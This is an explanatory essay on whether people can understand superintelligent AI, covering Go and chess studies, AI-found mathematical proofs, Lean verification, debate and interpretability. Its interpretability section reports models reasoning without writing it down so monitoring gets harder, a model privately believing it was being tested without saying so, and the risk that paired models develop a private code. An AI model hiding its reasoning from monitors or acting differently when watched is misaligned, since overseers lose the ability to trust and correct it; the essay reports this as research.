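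At most, universality implies that a person could follow the pattern once shown it. People are often much better at following an idea than at finding it. For example, someone who can't solve a crossword clue may easily understand the answer. Universality therefore doesn't make quality superintelligence impossible or unimportant.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun disagrees with some of the most prominent people in AI about whether human minds are general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that human intelligence is specialised. In its account, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and planning. People then defined "general" as whatever humans can do and concluded that humans are general.

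Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, as their main example. Ordinary computers now play much better than he does, and writing a program that strong isn't especially difficult. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. People don't notice such weaknesses because they have nobody better to compare themselves with.

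Hassabis and Musk objected in 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory, data and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that they feel general because they can't see their blind spots.

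Only a tiny fraction of possible rules can be described briefly. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> (a 309-digit number) different rules for assigning "yes" or "no" to each setting. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern and can be described only by listing every answer. With 300 switches, that list would have more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe.

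But a superintelligence couldn't store that list either. Counting all possible rules shows that every physical mind is specialised, but it is weak evidence about the gap between a human mind and a better one. Carlsen's losses to chess programs are more useful evidence, because chess is a problem on which another system does better. They don't show that he lacks any concept, though, since he may just be unable to look far enough ahead.

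The two sides mostly don't contradict each other. Hassabis and Musk are discussing what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are discussing what it can do with the resources it has. The second question is more relevant to whether people will understand a particular machine.

### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a practical version of the problem, calling an AI *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people can't think of all the options it might consider. Uncontainability follows from Vinge's principle when the domain is rich enough. An AI is *strongly* uncontainable if people also don't know all the rules of the domain, so they might not recognise its solution even if they saw it beforehand.

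Arbital gives the example of a person in the 11th century looking at plans for a modern air conditioner. That person could study every pipe in the drawing and still have no idea that the machine would cool a room. People in this position also can't tell how well a more capable agent might do, just as nobody in the 10th century could have worked out an upper limit for 20th-century technology.

The reader could be taught, though. A patient teacher would begin with what people already knew, such as that a wet cloth feels cold in the wind because drying takes heat away. The teacher could then slam a piston into a closed tube, which heats the air inside enough to light tinder. An air conditioner combines these effects. It squeezes a vapour until it gets hot, lets it lose that heat outdoors and turn into a liquid, and lets the liquid evaporate indoors, where it takes heat from the room.

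A bright reader might follow this in an afternoon. The electric motor would take longer, but the teacher could replace it with a water wheel. Reading the plans properly might take months, because the reader would also have to learn the symbols and units.

This reader is much more like the medieval doctor who had never heard of viruses than like the bee, because the reader lacks only some concepts and already has the language and curiosity needed to acquire them. A baby born in the 11th century and brought up today could become a heating engineer, but no upbringing could make a bee into one.

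The example may still overstate how well a person could learn from a superintelligence. Human teachers worked out concepts like pressure and heat for human students, and those concepts survived partly because people could pass them on. A superintelligence's concepts wouldn't have gone through this process. It might have to simplify them for us, and we would have trouble telling whether the simplified version left out something important.

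Even people who could learn how a machine works may have to decide whether to accept it before they have learned. Suppose a stranger offers to install the machine in the reader's house tomorrow. The reader can't yet tell an air conditioner from a device that fills the room with poison, so they have to decide whether to trust the stranger.

### Could an AI go beyond human concepts?

Everything so far assumes that a superintelligence would have concepts that people lack. Genewein and colleagues discuss a reason to doubt this, which they call the *abstraction barrier*. Current AI systems learn mainly from human writing, which already describes the world in human concepts. They may be extremely good at combining those concepts but unable to form fundamentally new ones.

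Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

The guess is reasonable, but nobody has tested it, and a single person from that time couldn't have done it either. People took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein and made many measurements along the way. A fair test would also let the model run experiments and keep what it learned.

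Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's co-authors, goes further and argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because this requires something that experiences the world and can connect it to symbols. That claim is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games and formed some concepts that even grandmasters lacked. But AlphaZero was given the exact rules of chess, so it didn't have to work out from raw observation what the pieces were.

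If the barrier is real, a single AI might stay near the human level except in speed and memory, though a large group of AIs could still become superintelligent. People would then have less reason to fear ideas they can't grasp. The AIs' work might be far too long for anyone to read, but it would consist of concepts humans already had.

Developers also have good reasons to try to break the barrier. Genewein and colleagues think this may require systems that form concepts directly from sensor data and test them by interacting with the world. Because it would form its own concepts, such a system would be more likely to make original discoveries in physics, and its explanations might be much harder to follow.

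### Closed in principle or closed in practice

An idea is beyond human understanding *in principle* if no amount of time, teaching or equipment would let people grasp it, and *in practice* if they could grasp it only under better conditions than they are likely to get. Nobody has produced an uncontroversial example of a theory that is beyond human understanding in principle. It is difficult to see how anyone could, because a person who understood a theory well enough to prove that it was an example would already have grasped a good deal of it.

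Progress gives some evidence about which kind of closure applies. Rats don't get better at prime-number mazes, but physics students get better at quantum mechanics. If people spent ten years studying a superintelligence's theory and could answer more questions about it every year, the theory probably wouldn't be closed in principle. A lack of progress would be harder to interpret, because a different teacher might succeed. For example, bumblebees never opened Bridges's two-step box alone, but some learned to by watching another bee.

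The two kinds of closure can have the same effect on someone who has to make a decision. Suppose a superintelligence designs a new type of nuclear reactor, and a physicist would need 60 years of study to understand why it is safe. A regulator who has six months to approve it is no better off than if no human could ever understand the design. The regulator could divide the work among 120 physicists, but this would help only if the design could be split into parts that can be understood separately.

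## What people have learned from systems that outperform them

Experts have already spent years studying programs that outperform them. Go players have done so since 2016, and chess players for longer. Mathematicians joined them in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems began to produce proofs that nobody had been able to find.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players had learned not to do this so early, because it lets the opponent build territory along the side. One commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a human playing the move as 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.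 AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

Lee said afterwards that he had taken AlphaGo for a machine that merely calculated probabilities, and that this move changed his mind. Other professionals soon explained it in ordinary Go terms: the stone gave up some territory at the side but gained influence over the centre. They already had every concept they needed to understand the move but hadn't considered playing it. Programs can overlook human moves in the same way. AlphaGo gave Lee's 78th move in the fourth game about the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and after he played it, the program played badly and lost.

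After strong Go programs became freely available in 2017, professionals began to play moves that their teachers would have criticised. The best-known is an early invasion of the corner, on the third line from both edges. Players used to avoid it because it gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. The programs played it often, and professionals came to agree that the wall is often worth less than they had thought.

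The gap between people and programs is huge. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600. (Nobody has played those games, since programs at that level get their ratings by playing each other.)

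### Did Go players get better?

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examines how the quality of professional Go play changed, using more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. They rated the human move as better when the difference between the two estimates was smaller.

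Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better play.

*Computers and chess masters* describes an earlier natural experiment by Shin's group that makes it unlikely that something else, such as better teaching, caused the improvement. Go players doing military service in the Korean army had no access to the programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access improved. The same article reports that Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program, and that the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

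It is harder to say whether the players understood more. The study counted a move as new if no earlier human game contained it, so a move that a player had copied from a program at home would also count. A program graded the moves, so the study measured how closely people had come to agree with programs, which have blind spots, as the ring attack on KataGo showed.

An experiment in *Hybrid social learning* suggests that people don't automatically retain what a machine shows them. The researchers arranged players in chains, where each saw the previous player's solution to a planning task. When an algorithm took a place in the chain, the next player did better, but the improvement soon faded further down. Go players can avoid this loss because they can return to a Go program whenever they like.

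### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Better moves don't show which ideas a player has learned, so researchers ran a more direct test with AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) had already found that many familiar human concepts appeared inside its network during training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

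AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. They searched for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from weaker alternatives. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.
2. They kept a pattern only if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
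3. They used examples of each concept to train another AI that didn't know it, and kept the concept only if this helped the second AI choose moves in new positions.
4. They turned each remaining concept into a set of chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores as percentages without saying which score belongs to whom. With 12 or 16 puzzles in each set, the percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

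| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's calculations | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One of the concepts involved provoking a weakness. In one puzzle, a bishop can go straight to a good square. AlphaZero instead moves it further along the diagonal, where a black pawn can advance to attack it, and then brings it back to the good square. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed. In one continuation, AlphaZero can then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

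The teaching seems to have failed for another concept, giving up a pawn to gain space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed its move in a later one, rejecting a pawn advance because Black seemed able to stay a pawn ahead. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn rules, such as bringing the king to safety early, and then give too little thought to moves that break them. AlphaZero has no such rules. It gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If that is the main difference, its concepts are mostly new combinations of things grandmasters already know.

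The numbers are small. The four grandmasters together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and one of them improved by only one puzzle. The later puzzles may also have been easier. No comparison group did both sets without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came just from learning that the answers tended to be strange.

The third step also limits what the study can show about human understanding in general. Schut and colleagues threw out any concept they couldn't teach to another AI, and they looked only for concepts that correspond to a simple kind of pattern in the network. The study therefore found that people can learn some of AlphaZero's superhuman ideas, but it didn't measure what fraction of its ideas they could learn.

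### Perfect play that nobody can explain

Chess also has the best example of superhuman play that people have mostly failed to understand. An *endgame table* lists every possible position with a few pieces left and the result of perfect play from each. To build one, a computer starts with every checkmate and works backwards, finding the positions from which a player can force mate in one move, then in two, and so on. The tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, cover about 424 trillion positions.

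People can learn from the simpler tables. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a table for the ending of queen against rook, which textbooks called an easy win for the queen. Walter Browne, the US champion, bet that he could win it against the computer within 50 moves. He failed, because the computer defended in ways that no human would. After studying the ending for a few weeks, he tried again and won on the 50th move, although perfect play would have taken 31. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn used tables of five-piece endings to write three books of advice for human players.

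In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in which a rook and knight need 243 moves to overcome two knights. Researchers in Moscow later found a seven-piece position in which the winning side needs 549 moves to give checkmate. Hundreds of moves pass with no visible progress. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and chess writer, wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves in these long wins no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

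The tables are only lists of results, so they contain no ideas that could be too deep for people. There may be no plan behind the 549 moves that can be stated more briefly than the moves themselves. If so, they are a real example of a true explanation that can't be compressed into pieces small enough for a human mind. A superintelligence without the table might not understand the ending either, though it might find a pattern that people have missed.

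### How quickly experts absorbed the new proofs

A mathematical proof is supposed to give reasons, so it should be easier to learn from than a table. In the autumn of 2026, experts had several proofs to work through.

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which you make n yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. According to the hypothesis, better methods could reduce the exponent by some factor, but the time would still grow exponentially. The complexity researcher Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers had posted simpler refutations within days. Simplifying a proof requires knowing which parts of it are essential,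 so this is good evidence that somebody understood it, unless they had an AI simplify it for them.

Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thought process, which he said is often more valuable than the solution. He expects AI to do most of the solving and people to be left with verifying and explaining, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

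In early November a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on certain problems. For yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote that experts had gone through the proof and understood it, but he didn't fully understand it himself. The company had shared the proof with leading researchers before announcing it, which left some time to work on the explanation. Even so, the people who understood it were a small group of specialists, as is often the case with human proofs.

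In October OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the paper ran to 49 pages, and that within a few weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the proof combined many things people had already toyed with.

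### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to understand. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who found it with Claude, released it only as Lean code and said he hadn't mastered all of it. He had chosen the general approach, but Claude then moved into areas outside his expertise. He warned that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports.

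Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the result, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". Many found this frustrating, because hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis and they had wanted a proof mainly for the new ideas it would bring. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the mathematician Terence Tao compared the achievement to strip-mining and said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago was more relaxed, writing that proof and understanding had become quite different things and that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

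The mathematician Daniel Litt had earlier given two reasons why people might fail to understand an AI's proof. The explanation might be bad, or the proof might be so complex that nobody could finish reading it in a lifetime. These two problems lead to very different forecasts, because somebody can fix a bad explanation.

Much of the trouble here came from bad explanation. Alpöge had joked that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, and some newspapers reported this as fact. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to cut the 17 million lines of code to about 76,000, or about 300,000 in a more readable version. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that even the shorter code isn't a line of reasoning written for mathematicians to study. At 50 lines to a page, though, the shorter code would fill about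 1,500 pages, a tenth of the length of the original human proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

People also grasped the main idea fairly soon. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that are divisible by very large numbers but can't themselves be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. The proof uses a far more elaborate version of this argument.

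The details are taking longer to learn. Rubinstein's guide, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright, so readers still need the Lean code for those proofs. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out the proof of one estimate it needs.

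AI is also doing a lot of the explaining. Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Other people have produced write-ups of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also with much help from AI, and as of 1 December nobody had reviewed either in full. An AI's explanation might leave out something important or make a step sound simpler than it is. In mathematics, readers can at least compare a doubtful passage with the code.

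Two weeks is also very little time. When Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, experts took about three years to write out the argument in full, even though it came from a human who could answer their questions. If mathematicians are still stuck on Claude's proof in 2030, that will be much better evidence that the proof is hard for people to understand.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

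Mathematicians could be sure of Claude's proof before they understood it because checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2<sup>67</sup> − 1.

He said finding these two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". The audience at his lecture could check them in the time of one long multiplication, without knowing how he had found them.

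Some claims are harder to check. Seeing White win one game does little to confirm that White can force mate in 549 moves, because Black could have replied differently at almost every move, and White needs an answer to each reply. Whether a weaker mind can check a stronger one's answer therefore depends on the question as well as on the minds.

Lean makes checking routine by requiring a proof to spell out every step. It starts from definitions and a few basic rules. For example, it defines the whole numbers using zero and the idea of "the next number after", and it defines addition with two rules:

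- n + 0 = n.
- n + (the number after m) = the number after (n + m).

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 starts with the fact that 2 is the number after 1. By the second rule, 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1, and 2 + 1 is the number after 2 + 0. By the first rule, 2 + 0 is 2, so 2 + 1 is 3 and 2 + 2 is 4. No step requires insight, and a program can check each one against the rules.

A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, does this checking. It rejects any step that doesn't follow, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. The kernel could contain a mistake, but programmers have written several versions of it in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. For the long version of the Riemann proof, Rubinstein ran all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel. A second, independent kernel checked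 the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. Six kernels accepted the short version.

Somebody still has to check two things that the kernel can't. One is that the author hasn't added an extra assumption. Lean can list every assumption a theorem uses, and Rubinstein found only the three standard ones. The other is that the statement means what people think it means. If a file defined "prime number" wrongly, the kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared the statement Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and found that they matched. Experts had already reviewed Mathlib's version. People therefore had to understand only a short statement, not 17 million lines of proof.

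### Questioning a much stronger prover

A proof checker has to read the whole proof, but in an *interactive proof* a weak verifier can become almost certain of the answer by asking a powerful prover unpredictable questions.

If you are colour-blind, you can still test a friend's claim that two balls that look identical to you are red and green. You hold one in each hand, put them behind your back, and decide at random whether to swap them. Then you show them to your friend and ask whether you swapped them. If the balls are different colours, your friend will always know. If they are identical, your friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, you can be confident that the balls differ, even though you still can't see the difference.

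The same approach works for enormous calculations. Suppose a list has one number for each way of making 100 yes-or-no choices, and a machine you don't trust claims to know their total. You could never add them up, but if a short formula gives each entry, you can test the claim as follows:

1. Write 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Ask the machine for a formula that shows how the total depends on the first choice.
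2. Put 0 into this formula, then 1, and check that the two results add up to the claimed total.
3. Pick a number at random from a very large range and put it into the formula instead. Ask the machine to justify that result in the same way, using the second choice.
4. After 100 rounds no choices are left, and you can calculate the one remaining value yourself.

If the total is wrong, the machine must give you a wrong formula in the first step, or it will fail the second step. But a wrong formula of this kind can agree with the right one at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. Your random number will therefore almost certainly turn the machine's false claim into another false claim, and after 100 rounds you will catch it. If you pick from a billion numbers and no choice is raised to more than the third power in the formulas, the machine's chance of fooling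 you is at most three in ten million.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on a method by Fortnow and others, proved that such conversations can verify any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. These include claims about who would win many kinds of board game with perfect play, provided the games are limited in length. So a weak mind can in principle check some claims that have no proof short enough for it to read. In practice, the prover might have to do more computation than any physical machine could, and the method is useful only for claims that are stated exactly.

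### Questions with no formal statement

Most questions people would want to ask a superintelligence, such as whether a new drug is safe, can't be stated exactly in Lean. Hindustan Times points out that in medicine and materials science, no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain.

People can still test such an answer. A drug trial doesn't require anyone to understand why the drug works, and doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. But trials are slow, they can miss rare or delayed harms, and some plans can be tried only once.

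Another possibility is to have two AIs argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), inspired by interactive proofs. They hoped that if one AI made a false argument, the other would find the flaw and explain it in terms the judge could follow.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether debates between language models help people answer questions about a story they haven't read, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 60% of the time on their own and 88% of the time after a debate between two AIs that had read the story. This is encouraging, but the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A judge deciding whether a new reactor is safe has no such text to rely on, and both debaters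 might be wrong about the same thing.

### Looking inside the system

People can also try to understand the system that gives an answer, which is the aim of a field called *interpretability*. The AlphaZero study used some of this field's methods. For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts produce their behaviour.

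Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work that is likely to make AI safer immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

One reason for the change is that what a model writes is becoming a worse guide to what it is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

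Researchers are having more success translating a model's internal activity into words than explaining the whole mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the model and describes it in English. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain much of the information in the numbers.

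When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings using other methods, because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code that looks like ordinary English but means something else.

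Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. An observer may learn from these tools what a system is "thinking" about without learning why its answer is right. For Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a description such as "considering how many steps the chain needs" would be true but of little use to a number theorist.

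### How far these cases generalise

All the successes come from domains that are unusually easy to study. Go and chess have exact rules, and anyone can replay a game or use a program to see what would have happened after a different move. Mathematicians can check each step of a proof. Researchers studying a superintelligence's plan for an economy would have none of these advantages. Achievements in mathematics also don't show that a system is superhuman at everything else. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

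These systems have also had many concepts in common with us. Claude's proofs use concepts that number theorists already know or can look up, and even AlphaZero played a game that people invented. Nobody has yet had to learn from a system that formed its own concepts from raw data, which would be harder.

People are also more likely to hear about attempts to understand a result when they succeed. Mathematicians tell colleagues when they reduce a proof to half a page, but usually not when they give up on one after a month. OpenAI released hundreds of results at once in October (377 by Superinteressante's count and 706 by Understanding AI's), and the half-page version covers only one of them. A proof about a famous problem attracts dozens of experts, but one in a neglected area may never have a careful reader. The Riemann proof is partly an exception, since reporters wrote about it largely because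 nobody understood it.

A better test would be to choose a random sample of AI results, give specialists a fixed time with each, and ask them to apply its main idea to a new problem. Schut and colleagues did something like this with chess puzzles, but they chose concepts that were teachable. A random sample would also include ideas that specialists might fail to learn.
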